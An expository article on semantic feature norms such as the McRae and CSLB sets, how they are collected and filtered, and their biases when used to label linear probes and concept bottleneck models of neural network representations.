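# Semantic feature norms as concept vocabularies for probing neural networks

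## What semantic feature norms are and why they are used to study neural networks

Semantic feature norms are datasets that record which features people list for everyday concepts and how many people list each one. In the entry for *car* in the most widely used English set, 18 of 30 participants wrote that a car has four wheels, 11 that it is expensive, 9 that it is fast and 9 that it is a vehicle. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) prints these four features as a sample of a longer entry. Psychologists began collecting such lists to study memory and word meaning. Neural network researchers now use them as a ready-made vocabulary of human concepts. For example, if people say that a car has wheels, researchers can check whether a language model's internal representation of *car* also contains that information.

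The *car* entry comes from the norms that McRae, Cree, Seidenberg and McNorgan published in 2005, known as the McRae norms. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), which tests a language model against them, reports that about 725 participants described 541 living and nonliving things, yielding 2,526 distinct features. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues called the McRae norms the gold standard when they published their own set in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (2013). Most of the network studies discussed below still start from the McRae norms.

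### How a property listing study works

The norms come from a property listing task, in which participants see a word and write down features of what it names. McRae, de Sa and Seidenberg (1997) detail the steps in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, an earlier and smaller study from the same group. They gave 300 students at McGill University a form with 20 concept names and room for ten features under each. Students were asked to list different types of features by thinking about how the thing looks, sounds, smells, feels and tastes, what people use it for and where, and background facts such as where it comes from. The form took about 40 minutes, and thirty people described each concept. According to *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024), the 2005 collection kept this layout: students at three universities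 received a list of concepts with ten blank lines and a similar request for physical, functional and other facts.

The raw answers are untidy. Devereux and colleagues ran the task online and published part of what their thirty participants wrote about *turtle*, after a first automatic clean-up. Twenty-three participants gave "has a shell", the most common answer, and 18 gave "does swim". Ten wrote that a turtle is a reptile, ten that it is an animal, and eight that it is green. Only one or two people gave answers such as "is shy", "is cold-blooded", or that turtles are slow on land and quick in the sea.

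Researchers then merge answers that differ only in wording. In the 1997 study, "used for transport", "people use it for transportation" and "transportation" all became "used for transportation". Similarly, the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* page says that "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all count towards "is tasty" for *apple*. McRae and his co-authors also dropped words like "usually" and "generally". They assumed the counts would reflect the same information, because fewer people should list a feature that fewer instances have. They split compound answers too, counting "has 4 wheels" as both "has 4 wheels" and "has wheels", and dividing "is green or red" into two features.

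Turning participants' answers into a list of features relies largely on judgement. McRae and his colleagues checked all but the most obvious interpretations with three colleagues who did not know the study. Devereux and colleagues identified synonyms by checking which participants had written each phrase. Entirely different participants had written "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric", which suggests that the phrases expressed the same idea, so the team merged them. They also had to correct software errors by hand, such as deleting the extra feature "does lay", which the software had split from "does lay eggs". Chaigneau (2020), in *Eliciting semantic properties*, notes that such studies need more explicit design criteria and points to a primer that covers each decision about instructions, processing and weighting.

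The last step removes rare answers. Both the 1997 study and the McRae norms keep a feature for a concept only if at least five of the thirty participants listed it, which is meant to retain shared knowledge and drop one person's associations. In the 1997 study, this reduced 9,618 different features to 1,242. The earlier merging can determine whether a feature meets the cut-off. In the *turtle* data, four people wrote "is endangered" and two others expressed the same thought in a different form. Together, the six responses would pass a cut-off of five, but neither version would pass if they were counted separately.

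What remains is a table with one row for each concept and one column for each feature. Each cell holds the production frequency, the number of participants who listed that feature for that concept, or zero where too few did. Three rows and two columns of the 1997 table look like this:

| Concept | flies | has feathers |
|---|---|---|
| eagle | 13 | 16 |
| ostrich | 0 | 22 |
| carrot | 0 | 0 |

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) treats the full McRae norms as a matrix with a row for each of 541 concepts and a column for each of 2,526 features. It contains 7,259 concept-feature pairs, so only about half of one per cent of the cells are nonzero. (*Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) counts 2,524 features; small differences like this are common in the literature.) A concept has between 6 and 26 features, 13.4 on average. The features are whole predicates,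 such as "has bristles" and "used on hair" for a brush, an example from *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023). Each concept is therefore a vector of 2,526 numbers, and researchers can compute how similar two concepts are from the angle between their vectors.

Production frequency measures how many people thought a feature worth writing down, which depends on more than whether the feature is true. Only 13 of 30 participants wrote that an eagle flies, though the other 17 presumably knew it. A zero therefore does not mean that a feature is false. One participant of the 30 wrote that turtles are cold-blooded, so with a cut-off of five, the table would mark this true feature as absent.

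### Taxonomic and attributive features

The McRae entry for *duck* includes "is a bird", "is an animal", "waddles", "quacks", "has webbed feet", "lives in ponds" and "hunted by people". The first two are taxonomic features, which name a category that ducks belong to. The others are attributive features, which here means all features that don't name a category, including parts, colours, habits and uses. The McRae norms include annotations that distinguish the two types.

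Psychologists often leave out the taxonomic features. Devereux and colleagues removed them from all their reported results because researchers who study conceptual representation do not normally regard them as true semantic features, though the downloadable files keep them, with a tag. The distinction also matters for work on neural networks, because features tend to occur together. In the 1997 norms, "flies" and "has feathers" share 43% of their variance, so each predicts the other fairly well. If a network represents only that a duck is a bird, a researcher can predict wings, feathers and a beak from that alone, and may wrongly conclude that the network represents each of them.

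### What psychologists made the norms for

Feature listing became a standard tool in the 1970s. Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list attributes of things like fruits and vehicles, and scored each item by how many attributes it shared with other members of its category. People judged the items with high scores most typical. No attribute had to be common to all members, a pattern Rosch and Mervis called family resemblance.

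Later work used norms to build models of semantic memory, the store of general knowledge about what things are. In 1997, McRae and his co-authors built a small neural network that computed a word's meaning as a pattern of features. They took the features from their norms because earlier modellers had made theirs up. They also found, without having to build it in, that living things had far more pairs of features that tend to occur together across concepts than artifacts did (33.4 against 13.9), though both had about the same number of features (16.5 and 15.0 on average). Other researchers had used this difference in pairs to model why patients with Alzheimer's disease may lose knowledge of one kind of thing before the other. Devereux and colleagues list more studies that use norms to study brain damage or interpret brain scans.

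Feature norms can be used without assuming that a concept *is* a list of features. The 1997 paper assumes only that people draw on their knowledge when they write a list, so the list is a "window" into that knowledge and not a literal record. There are good reasons to assume no more than this. Psychologists have asked people about a horse that surgeons alter to look like a zebra, and which then behaves like a zebra but still gives birth to horses. To decide what the animal is, people have to reason about biology, and a list of visible features is of little help. The listing task also fails for some ordinary concepts that people presumably have. Participants in the 1997 study found it "strange" to list features for broad categories, and 23% of their responses to *furniture* were pieces of furniture. McRae and his co-authors left the category names out of almost all their later analyses.

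### Embeddings, probes and bottleneck models

A neural network that processes language represents each word as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe produce static word embeddings. They learn one vector per word based on which words occur together in large amounts of text, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The GloVe vectors in *Feature2Vec* (2019), for example, have 300 numbers each and cover 685,000 word forms. The *bank* of a river and the *bank* that lends money share a single static vector. Language models such as BERT instead compute contextual representations, in which each occurrence of a word gets its own vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Image encoders similarly turn a photograph into a vector.

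These vectors work well in practice, but no single number in them stands for a property such as "has wheels". As Chersoni and colleagues explain, the information is spread over all the dimensions, and many scholars hold that one can read a word's content only from its position relative to other words.

A word's position relative to other words in the vector space makes it possible to predict its features. Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, give a toy example in which we know the features of *cat* and *truck* but not those of *dog*. The vector for *dog* is much closer to *cat* than to *truck*, so we infer that a dog probably also has four legs and claws and is a pet.

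A linear probe turns this idea into a test. To build one for "has wheels", a researcher takes the network's vectors for several hundred concepts and labels each one from the "has wheels" column of the norms. The probe is a very simple classifier. It multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "has wheels" if the total is high enough:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

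Here x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the concept's vector. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, while the network stays frozen. Researchers then test the probe on concepts that were not in its training data. If it separates *tractor* from *turnip*, they usually conclude that the vectors contain information about wheels. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might infer the answer from very indirect cues. Some studies apply the same logic but use a regression to predict the whole row of features at once.

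One of the main disputes in this field is whether successfully predicting a feature from a concept's vector shows that the vector encodes that feature. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that it does not. They report that the common mapping methods can predict even random features to some degree, and that good scores mostly reflect which concepts lie near each other in the vector space. On their account, the prediction in the *dog* example succeeds only because dogs resemble cats, and it does not show whether the vector for *dog* encodes claws.

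A concept bottleneck model is designed with named concepts built in, whereas a probe looks for them in a finished network. The model's first stage takes an input, such as a photograph, and scores each concept on a list, such as "has webbed feet" or "has wheels". The second stage uses only those scores to pick an answer, such as *duck*. A person can therefore see which features led to the answer, and can correct a score that is plainly wrong to see whether the answer changes.

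### Why the list of concepts comes from outside the network

Probes and bottleneck models both need a list of concepts in advance. The researcher has to decide that "has wheels" is worth testing and know which things have wheels, and the network's unlabelled vectors don't provide either piece of information. One could search the vectors for recurring patterns without a list, but someone would still have to name the patterns.

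The simplest way to get feature names is for researchers to choose them. Linguists have long described words with hand-picked components. For example, *enter* involves movement and a path but no causation. Chersoni and colleagues argue that such components are usually too coarse to distinguish a painter from a violinist, and that marking a feature as present or absent can't show that it is more central to one concept than to another. Norms do better on both points because they contain thousands of specific features and weight each one by the number of people who listed it for a given concept.

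Researchers' intuitions about concepts can also be wrong. In the early 1990s, Shelton and Martin tested whether reading one word speeds up the recognition of a second word with a similar meaning. They chose pairs such as *duck* and *cow* by intuition and found little or no effect. McRae and his co-authors replied that the pairs were not similar enough for a fair test. Raters gave those pairs an average similarity of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.4 for the pairs in the 1997 study. With norms, researchers can count the features two concepts share instead of judging their similarity by intuition.

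The McRae norms are also useful for studying networks because they are older than any of the language models that researchers now test with them. Nobody could have picked the features to suit a particular network, and different teams can apply the same list to different systems. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* traces the use of the norms from early statistical models of word meaning to contextual language models. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) still takes its human reference values from them. For a concept such as *cucumber* and a pair of opposed features such as "cool" and "warm", it divides the production frequency of one feature by the total for both, with a small smoothing constant. It then compares the result with a language model's preference between the two matching sentences.

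Feature norms are laborious to collect. In the 1997 study, 300 people spent 40 minutes each listing features for 200 names, which makes 200 hours of work before the answers were merged. This is why most norms cover only a few hundred words. The McRae norms are also limited to concrete nouns, so a researcher who wants to probe what a network represents about verbs or abstract ideas needs a different set.

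## Choosing a norm set

Besides the McRae norms, three English sets record production frequencies. Devereux and colleagues collected the CSLB norms, which cover more concrete nouns than the McRae norms do. *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events* (Vinson and Vigliocco, 2008) also covers verbs and nouns for events. *English semantic feature production norms* (Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell, 2019) presents the largest set, which includes adjectives and abstract words.

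| Norm set | Concepts | Features | Participants | Cut-off | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 2,526 | about 725 (30 per concept) | 5 of 30 participants | concrete nouns |
| CSLB | 638 | 2,725 | 123 (30 per concept) | 2 of 30 participants | concrete nouns |
| Vinson and Vigliocco | 456 | 1,029 | about 280 (20 per word) | total of 9 across all words | 240 nouns, 216 verbs |
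| Buchanan and colleagues | 4,436 | 3,981 single words | 3,065, plus those in two merged sets | 16% of participants, or top five for the word | 70% nouns, 15% adjectives, 12% verbs, 2% other |

The CSLB feature total comes from *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, in which Lucy and Gauthier (2017) tested word embeddings against both McRae and CSLB. The total for the Buchanan set comes from *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*.

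### CSLB and its cut-off

Devereux and colleagues selected 490 of the 541 McRae concepts for their own norms, CSLB, to replicate the McRae norms as far as possible. They also tried to include a closely related concept for every concept. In the McRae norms, *dandelion* is the only flower, so "is a flower" looks unique to dandelions. CSLB adds *buttercup*, *daisy*, *sunflower* and *pansy*.

The McRae and CSLB norms both have thirty participants per concept, but CSLB draws on far fewer people overall. Its 123 participants could return for up to 11 sessions of 30 concepts each. On average, each person described about 156 of the 638 concepts, compared with about 22 in the McRae norms. One person's habits, such as always mentioning colour, can therefore affect many more rows in the CSLB table than in the McRae table.

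Some later papers give the CSLB cut-off as two participants, and others give it as five. Devereux and colleagues state that they released every feature that at least two participants listed, so that researchers could choose their own cut-off. They used a cut-off of five only to compare CSLB with the McRae norms on equal terms.

The usual total of 2,725 features for the CSLB norms seems to include only features that at least five people gave. It works out to 16.1 features per concept, which is close to the average of 14.4 that Devereux and colleagues found at a cut-off of five, without taxonomic features, for the 415 concepts that CSLB shares with the McRae norms. A cut-off of two should give many more. In their published sample of answers for *turtle*, 35 phrases came from at least two people and only 12 from at least five, though later merging would reduce both numbers. Researchers who use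 CSLB should therefore state which cut-off they applied, because "the CSLB norms" could mean two quite different tables.

### Verbs, events and single-word features

Vinson and Vigliocco's 456 words are 169 nouns for objects, 71 nouns for events and 216 verbs. When a word could be a noun or a verb, they showed students a form such as "the blink" or "to blink", and never put both on the same list. They also gave different instructions from McRae and his co-authors. Students had to define each word with features that would distinguish it from similar words, and to avoid pure associations. A sample answer for *to write* included "communication", "requires paper" and "uses hands".

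They counted how many students listed a feature for each of the 456 words, added up the counts, and dropped the feature if the total was below nine. This removed a feature that eight of twenty students listed for one word and nobody listed for any other, but kept a feature that only one student listed for each of nine words. A nonzero cell in this set can therefore reflect one person's answer, whereas the McRae cut-off requires five people to list the feature for the same concept.

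Events also have sparser descriptions than objects. Among words of similar familiarity, the production frequencies of a word's features summed to an average of 97 for events and 122 for animals. The average correlation between pairs of features was also lower for events (0.081) than for animals (0.146), so one event feature should be somewhat harder to predict from another.

Buchanan and colleagues collected features for 1,914 new words, added them to 1,808 from their earlier work, and merged in the McRae norms and the Vinson and Vigliocco norms. The newest answers come from 198 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who earned five cents per survey. Some workers pasted text from Wikipedia, and the team estimates that about 2% of surveys were unusable for this or similar reasons.

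Buchanan and colleagues split features into single words, which is the main drawback of their norms for probing. "Four legs" becomes two features, "four" and "legs", and "found in kitchens" becomes "found" and "kitchen". They also reduce words to their roots and store the endings separately, so "beautifully" counts as "beauty". A probe for "four" would have to group things with four legs and things with four wheels, and it isn't clear what its success would show about the network.

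Splitting matters much less when researchers are only measuring how similar two words are. Similarities based on the split features correlate at 0.84 with similarities based on the original phrases in the McRae norms and the Vinson and Vigliocco norms.

The Buchanan lists also resemble free associations, the first words that come to mind when people see a word. Buchanan and colleagues found 52% of the pairs from their own collections in a large set of association norms, compared with 24% for McRae and 15% for Vinson and Vigliocco. They attribute the difference to the adjectives and other parts of speech that the two older sets lack. Single-word features are probably also easier to match with single-word associations. The overlap matters for work on static word embeddings because a word and its associate may often occur together in text, and a probe could succeed for that reason alone.

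### How far the sets agree

The same concept gets similar but not identical features in different sets. Buchanan and colleagues compared the feature lists for words that appear in more than one set, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same features in the same proportions. The averages for the three pairs of sets ranged from 0.66 to 0.72. Devereux and colleagues compared the similarities between concepts in CSLB with those in the McRae norms and found a correlation of 0.62.

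A result that holds in only one norm set may depend on how one team collected and merged participants' answers. To guard against this, Lucy and Gauthier formed their hypotheses on the McRae norms and then tested them on CSLB. This is a useful check on the wording and the participants, but a weaker one on the choice of concepts, since most CSLB concepts are also in the McRae norms.

### How few features can train a probe

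A norm set with thousands of features supports far fewer probes than that, because most features apply to only a few concepts. The average is 2.87 concepts per feature in the McRae norms and 3.78 in CSLB. If only two concepts have a feature, the probe has one positive example for training and one for testing, which is too few to show whether it has learned the feature.

Lucy and Gauthier removed concepts that don't correspond to exactly one word vector. They dropped ambiguous names such as *tank*, which can mean a vehicle or a container, along with *dunebuggy*, which had no GloVe vector. From CSLB they also removed two-word names. This left 515 McRae concepts and 597 CSLB concepts. They then kept only features listed for at least five concepts, which left 775 features in CSLB and 267 in the McRae norms, about one in ten of the original McRae features.

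Five positives are still very few. If only five of 515 concepts have a feature, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. If the vectors have 300 numbers each, the probe must also learn 300 weights with only five positive examples. The section on training probes covers how researchers deal with both problems.

The filter also removes the features that best distinguish one concept from another. In the comparison by Devereux and colleagues, an average McRae concept had 12.2 features, and 4.1 of them occurred in only one or two concepts. Probes trained on the remaining features can test whether a network represents what many animals share, but they can test little of what distinguishes each one.

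CSLB has almost three times as many trainable features, partly because of how Devereux and colleagues prepared it. They added related concepts, which gave more features a second or third positive example. They also looked for features that might be two wordings of one feature, such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb", by checking which features occurred with similar concepts, even if not the same ones. Merging such pairs combines their positive examples.

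These steps seem to explain only part of the difference. When Devereux and colleagues compared the sets at a cut-off of five participants, CSLB had 598 features that occurred in three or more concepts, about a third more than the 446 in the McRae norms. The lower cut-off in the released CSLB files probably accounts for much of the rest, because a feature counts as a positive example for a concept even if only two people listed it, so there is less agreement on the extra positives.

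### Sorting features into types

Researchers often want to know whether a network represents some kinds of knowledge better than others, such as what things look like compared with what they are for. Each set has labels for this, but the schemes differ:

| Norm set | Feature types |
|---|---|
| McRae | taxonomic, encyclopaedic, function, visual motion, visual form and surface, visual colour, sound, touch, taste |
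| CSLB | taxonomic, encyclopaedic, functional, visual, other perceptual |
| Vinson and Vigliocco | visual, other perceptual, functional, motoric, other |

Lucy and Gauthier call the mapping between the McRae and CSLB labels "far from perfect", even though the labels look as if they should correspond. For example, "is for football" is functional in CSLB, but the comparable McRae feature, "associated with football games", is encyclopaedic. Features about swimming, flying and eating are functional in CSLB but perceptual in the McRae norms, which have a type for visible motion.

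Within a single norm set, some feature types also cover different kinds of features. The encyclopaedic type includes facts such as "is cold-blooded" and opinions such as "is scary" and "is cool". The functional type includes both what a thing does ("does dive") and what people do to it ("is hit"). Lucy and Gauthier suggest that a feature such as "has a steering wheel" may be both perceptual and conceptual, but each feature gets only one type label.

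Vinson and Vigliocco allowed more than one label per feature, so their percentages add up to 118%. They separate what a thing is for from how people use it or how it moves, because brain damage can affect one kind of knowledge and spare the other. Their scheme has no taxonomic type, so category names go under "other", the largest type at 37.6%, together with facts such as "from Africa". Researchers who want to exclude taxonomic features have to find them by hand.

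These labels can change a study's conclusion. Suppose probes predict "flies" and "swims" well from a set of embeddings but predict colours badly. The good scores raise the average for perceptual features under the McRae scheme, but under the CSLB scheme they raise the average for functional features, which makes the embeddings appear to have a larger perceptual gap. Lucy and Gauthier reduced this risk by comparing clearly perceptual types with functional and taxonomic features, and by leaving encyclopaedic features out of their formal predictions, but they still had to count flying and swimming as functional when they used CSLB.

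### Rating norms

Researchers can avoid most of the empty cells by using rating norms, in which people score every word on a fixed list of dimensions. The largest differences between the datasets are who chose the columns and what a cell contains:

| Dataset | Language | Who chose the columns | What a cell contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, CSLB, Vinson and Vigliocco, Buchanan and colleagues | English | participants | how many people listed the feature |
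| Leuven | Dutch | participants | whether people judged that the feature applies |
| Binder | English | researchers | how relevant a dimension is to the word |
| Lancaster | English | researchers | how strongly people experience the word's meaning through a sense or body part |
| Glasgow | English | researchers | a score for a general property, such as familiarity |

The Binder ratings cover 65 dimensions of experience, including sensory, motor, spatial, emotional and social ones. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratings for 534 words. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* explains that the dimensions correspond to known regions of brain activation and to areas of perception and thought. For example, the word *song* might score high on "Audition" and lower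 on "Vision".

The Lancaster norms have fewer dimensions and many more words. They cover about 40,000 concepts, according to Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. Six dimensions are perceptual, covering the five familiar senses and interoception (sensations from inside the body). The other five record how much an action involves the hand and arm, foot and leg, head, mouth or torso. The Glasgow norms have ratings for more general properties, such as how concrete or emotionally arousing a word is.

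A low rating, unlike a zero in feature norms, means that people considered the dimension and scored it low. Every rated word also provides a training example for every dimension, which avoids the problem of features with only one or two positives. Researchers usually train a regression to predict the score, whereas a probe for a listed feature predicts yes or no.

The Binder and Lancaster norms are less detailed. Neither has a dimension corresponding to "has wheels", so a researcher can use them to test whether a network represents *tractor* as something people see, but not whether it represents a tractor's parts. The choice of dimensions also limits what a study can find, because participants can't add a kind of knowledge that the researchers left out.

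Some chosen dimensions also overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues collected Lancaster-style ratings for 3,000 Mandarin words and found a correlation of 0.81 between taste and smell. Only 12% of the variation in the torso ratings was independent of the other dimensions. Head movement was the strongest dimension for only one of the words. Good probe scores on all eleven dimensions of such data would therefore count as fewer than eleven separate findings.

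The psychNorms collection gives researchers a wider choice of ratings. Hussain and colleagues screened 3,056 articles and added norms from existing collections, for a total of 292 word norms in 27 categories. Some of these measure how often a word appears in text or how quickly people recognise it, rather than what it means. A probe that predicts one of them may have found only information about how people use or process the word.

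The Leuven norms, which De Deyne and colleagues published in 2008, combine the two approaches. People first listed features, and others then judged whether each feature applied to each member of a category. This second step, called feature verification, fills in entries in the concept-by-feature matrix while keeping the features that participants came up with. Buchanan and colleagues describe the resulting judgements as reliable and note that they connect concepts and features more densely than listing alone. Judging every pair is laborious, and some newer sets use language models to do part of this work.

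### Matching the set to the question

For features of concrete nouns, CSLB is the better first choice because it supports more probes. Its files also record the different wordings behind each feature, such as "lives in the sea", "lives in the ocean" and "is marine", which helps researchers recognise the same feature in a model's written answers. The McRae norms remain useful for comparison with earlier studies and for work on contextual representations. They have separate entries for the meanings of 20 ambiguous words, such as *hose* (a water hose or leggings), so a researcher can test whether a word's vector in a sentence predicts the features of the right meaning.

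Vinson and Vigliocco's norms suit questions about verbs, since they keep features as phrases and include nouns for the same events as the verbs. The Buchanan set covers abstract words and adjectives much better, but its single-word features suit comparisons between words better than probes for individual features. Buchanan and colleagues dropped the McRae instruction to consider only the noun meaning, so a word that can be both a noun and a verb may have features of both in one row.

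A study that asks how strongly a feature applies to a concept needs ratings, because production frequencies don't measure this. The Lancaster norms are the natural choice for the senses and bodily action, especially when a study needs thousands of training words. Their interoception dimension is particularly relevant to emotion words. The Binder ratings cover more kinds of experience but far fewer words.

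Feature norms also exist in Italian, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch, and Buchanan and colleagues list one set for blind people. Ratings are available in more languages and sometimes for more words. The Mandarin set from Chen and colleagues includes nouns, verbs and adjectives, while an earlier Mandarin set with the same eleven dimensions covered only 664 nouns. A Spanish set rates 4,565 verbs by the body parts involved. Translating an English set is risky because familiar concepts differ even between countries that share a language. Devereux and colleagues left out 51 McRae concepts, including *cougar*, *chickadee* and *caribou*, because they did not suit British participants.

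## Finding the biases in what people list

A norm table contains what particular people chose to write about a concept, under particular instructions, after researchers edited their answers. Each step affects which cells are filled. A researcher who overlooks this may credit or blame a network for a pattern that comes from the norms. Most of the biases below leave traces in the published files, so a user can look for them before training anything.

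### Features that most things share

When people describe something, they mostly mention what sets it apart. Lenci, Baroni and colleagues (2013) note in *BLIND* that people describing a canary mention its colour and size, but not that it is alive or has two eyes. The *turtle* answers that Devereux and colleagues published show the same pattern. Most participants mentioned the shell, but only four mentioned skin and two a head. Both who mentioned the head called it small, and at least three of the four who mentioned skin called it scaly or tough. Participants seem to have named an ordinary part only when there was something unusual about it.

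This habit has an odd effect when compound answers are split. Devereux and colleagues turned "has a long neck" into "has a long neck" and "has a neck". If people mention necks mainly when they are long, the "has a neck" column will be positive for giraffes and swans and zero for dogs. A probe trained on that column learns something closer to "has a remarkable neck". A concept bottleneck model trained on it could give a photograph of a dog a low score for "has a neck", which a person checking the model would take for a mistake about dogs.

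McRae and his co-authors knew about this bias and considered it a strength. According to *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian* (Kremer and Baroni, 2010), their reason was that general features play only a small role in identifying objects and in understanding and producing language. This is a fair argument for a model of how people tell a canary from a robin, since both have eyes. It doesn't apply to probing, where every zero becomes a training label and a canary is wrongly labeled as having no eyes.

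Two measures that Kremer and Baroni publish with their norms help to find such columns. The distinctiveness of a feature is 1 divided by the number of concepts that people listed it for. Its cue validity for a concept is the share of its total production frequency that comes from that concept:

cue validity = production frequency for this concept / sum of production frequencies for all concepts

Suppose 12 people list "has a neck" for *giraffe*, 6 list it for *swan*, and nobody lists it for anything else. The feature's distinctiveness is 1/2 and its cue validity for *giraffe* is 12/18, or 0.67. Both are far too high for a feature that most animals have. A user can sort the features by distinctiveness and read down the list for others like it. A user can also pick a few features true of every mammal and count how many mammals in the table have them listed.

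### Features that come to mind and are easy to say

People leave out some features that are in plain view. In an example from *Principled connections guide semantic feature production*, people often recall that scissors cut but tend not to recall that they have handles. The paper's explanation is that people first recall the features they link most closely to a kind of thing. One sign of such a link is that people accept sentences like "all normal scissors cut things".

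Other features are hard to put into words. Kremer and Baroni point out that it is easier to write that people use a door than to describe the position and size of its handle. People can recognise many animals by the way they move, but have trouble describing the movement except in a few simple cases such as "a frog jumps". Lenci and colleagues add that a person may know a part of an object without knowing what that part is called.

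Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings*, propose a broader bias towards things people can see, hear or touch. They compared concreteness ratings for the 4,436 words in the Buchanan norms with ratings for the features people listed, and concluded that features tend to be more concrete than the words that prompt them, even for very abstract words. Their main evidence is a regression intercept of 2.78, which they interpret as the predicted concreteness of the features for a word with a concreteness of zero. However, they state in the notes to their results that they centred the predictor on its mean, so the intercept is the prediction for a word of average concreteness and can't support a claim about the most abstract words. The correlation of 0.83 between the concreteness of words and that of their features is better evidence, and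 it suggests mainly that concrete words prompt concrete features.

Features that are hard to describe matter more for image encoders. An encoder may represent proportions, posture and the exact shape of a part, but a norm set has few columns for these. The loss is also serious for a bottleneck model, because its second stage receives only the feature scores. Devereux and colleagues found that *moose* and *buffalo* had highly similar features in both the McRae norms and CSLB, although few people would confuse photographs of the two. Looking for pairs like this, with similar rows but obviously different appearances, is a quick way to find where a vocabulary lacks visual detail.

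### What a concept lacks

People seldom list what a concept does not have or do. In the sample of *turtle* answers, the only negative one is from a participant who wrote that turtles are not dangerous. Nobody needs to write that a turtle has no wheels, so the table gives *turtle* a zero for "has wheels", just as it does for true features that nobody thought of.

People usually mention that something lacks a feature because a reader might expect it to have one. It is informative to say that a penguin doesn't fly, but not that a carrot doesn't. If a norm set has a column for "does not fly", its positive examples will probably be flightless birds, with carrots and hammers among the negatives. A probe could then score well by finding flightless birds, and a researcher who took the column's name literally would conclude that the network represents the absence of flight.

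A user can search the feature names for words such as "not", "no", "cannot" and "without" to see which concepts have negative features. Lenci and colleagues make this easier by marking whether each participant asserted or denied a feature. Sets that split answers into single words need an extra check, because cleaning programs often delete common words, and deleting "not" would turn "not dangerous" into "dangerous".

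### The choice of concepts

Most norms cover concrete nouns at the everyday level of naming, such as *dog* and *chair*, and have few entries for broader terms like *animal* or narrower ones like *poodle*. Brown, Yee and colleagues, including McRae, write in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range of Semantic Relations* that the method does not easily cover adjectives (*awkward*), adverbs (*quickly*), or abstract nouns and verbs (*equity* and *racialize*).

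The Buchanan norms include abstract words, but Pattullo and colleagues found that people listed fewer features for them (a correlation of 0.39 between concreteness and the number of features per person) and agreed less about which ones (0.29). Abstract words therefore tend to have fewer entries in their rows, and any cut-off based on agreement removes more of what people wrote about them. For nouns such as *freedom* and *jealousy*, the participants in *BLIND* listed very few parts or perceptual qualities but many events, abstract ideas and personal judgements. A vocabulary that comes from tools and animals has few columns for such features, so a bottleneck model that uses it would represent little of an abstract topic.

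How distinctive a feature looks also depends on the other concepts in the set, as with *dandelion*, the only flower in the McRae norms. For the 415 concepts that the McRae norms and CSLB share, the average distinctiveness of a concept's features was 0.35 in the McRae norms and 0.26 in CSLB. The average concept had 8 pairs of correlated features in the McRae norms and 15 in CSLB. In each of the ten largest categories, concepts were also more alike in CSLB. Devereux and colleagues suggest that these differences may have arisen because they added related concepts and because their software merged synonyms more consistently.

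Common features look unique in a set with few related concepts, while in a set with many, features occur together, which makes it easier for a probe to succeed by recognising the category alone. To see how much a feature's distinctiveness depends on which concepts were selected, a user can delete all the birds but one, recompute distinctiveness, and note which features now look unique to the remaining bird. Repeating this for other categories shows which parts of the set are already that sparse.

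### Who the participants are

The McRae participants were university students. For CSLB, Devereux and colleagues recruited right-handed native speakers of British English aged 18 to 40. Researchers have also studied whether people who speak other languages, or who have had different experiences, list the same features.

To compare languages, Kremer and Baroni tested 73 German-speaking and 69 Italian-speaking pupils in Bolzano, a northern Italian city where the two groups live side by side but mostly do not grow up bilingual. The pupils described 50 concrete objects for imaginary alien visitors who knew every word of the language except the object's name. On average, about 35 pupils in each group described each object.

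The two groups gave broadly similar answers. At least ten German speakers produced each of 187 concept-feature pairs, and at least ten Italian speakers produced each of 196, with 117 pairs common to both groups. Ten overall measures, such as the number of features per concept and their distinctiveness, did not differ significantly. Kremer and Baroni conclude that the task mostly draws on knowledge that doesn't depend on language. But they chose groups with similar living conditions, so their result does not show how much lists would differ between cultures. The study also used only 50 concepts, so the lack of a significant difference is fairly weak evidence that there is none.

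Language did affect the taxonomic features. Italian speakers called something an "object" 72 times, a "construction" 36 times and a "structure" 16 times, while German speakers never used any of these. According to Kremer and Baroni, the Italian word *oggetto* is somewhat more concrete than the German *Objekt* and less colloquial than *Sache*, so it fits more naturally in a definition. A probe for "is an object" would have positive examples in the Italian norms and none in the German ones, even though both groups of pupils presumably had the same knowledge of the things they described.

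Lenci and colleagues studied the effect of experience. They asked 22 Italians who had been blind from birth and 26 sighted Italians of similar age and education to describe 50 nouns and 20 verbs aloud. Of the concept-feature pairs that at least five blind participants gave, at least five sighted participants also gave 74%. The production frequencies of these shared pairs had a correlation of 0.74. The two groups differed more in the types of features they mentioned:

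| Feature type | Blind participants | Sighted participants |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual qualities, such as "yellow" or "round" | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Quantities, such as "four" | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Parts | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Places | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Events and actions | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| Personal evaluations | 3.8% | 2.5% |

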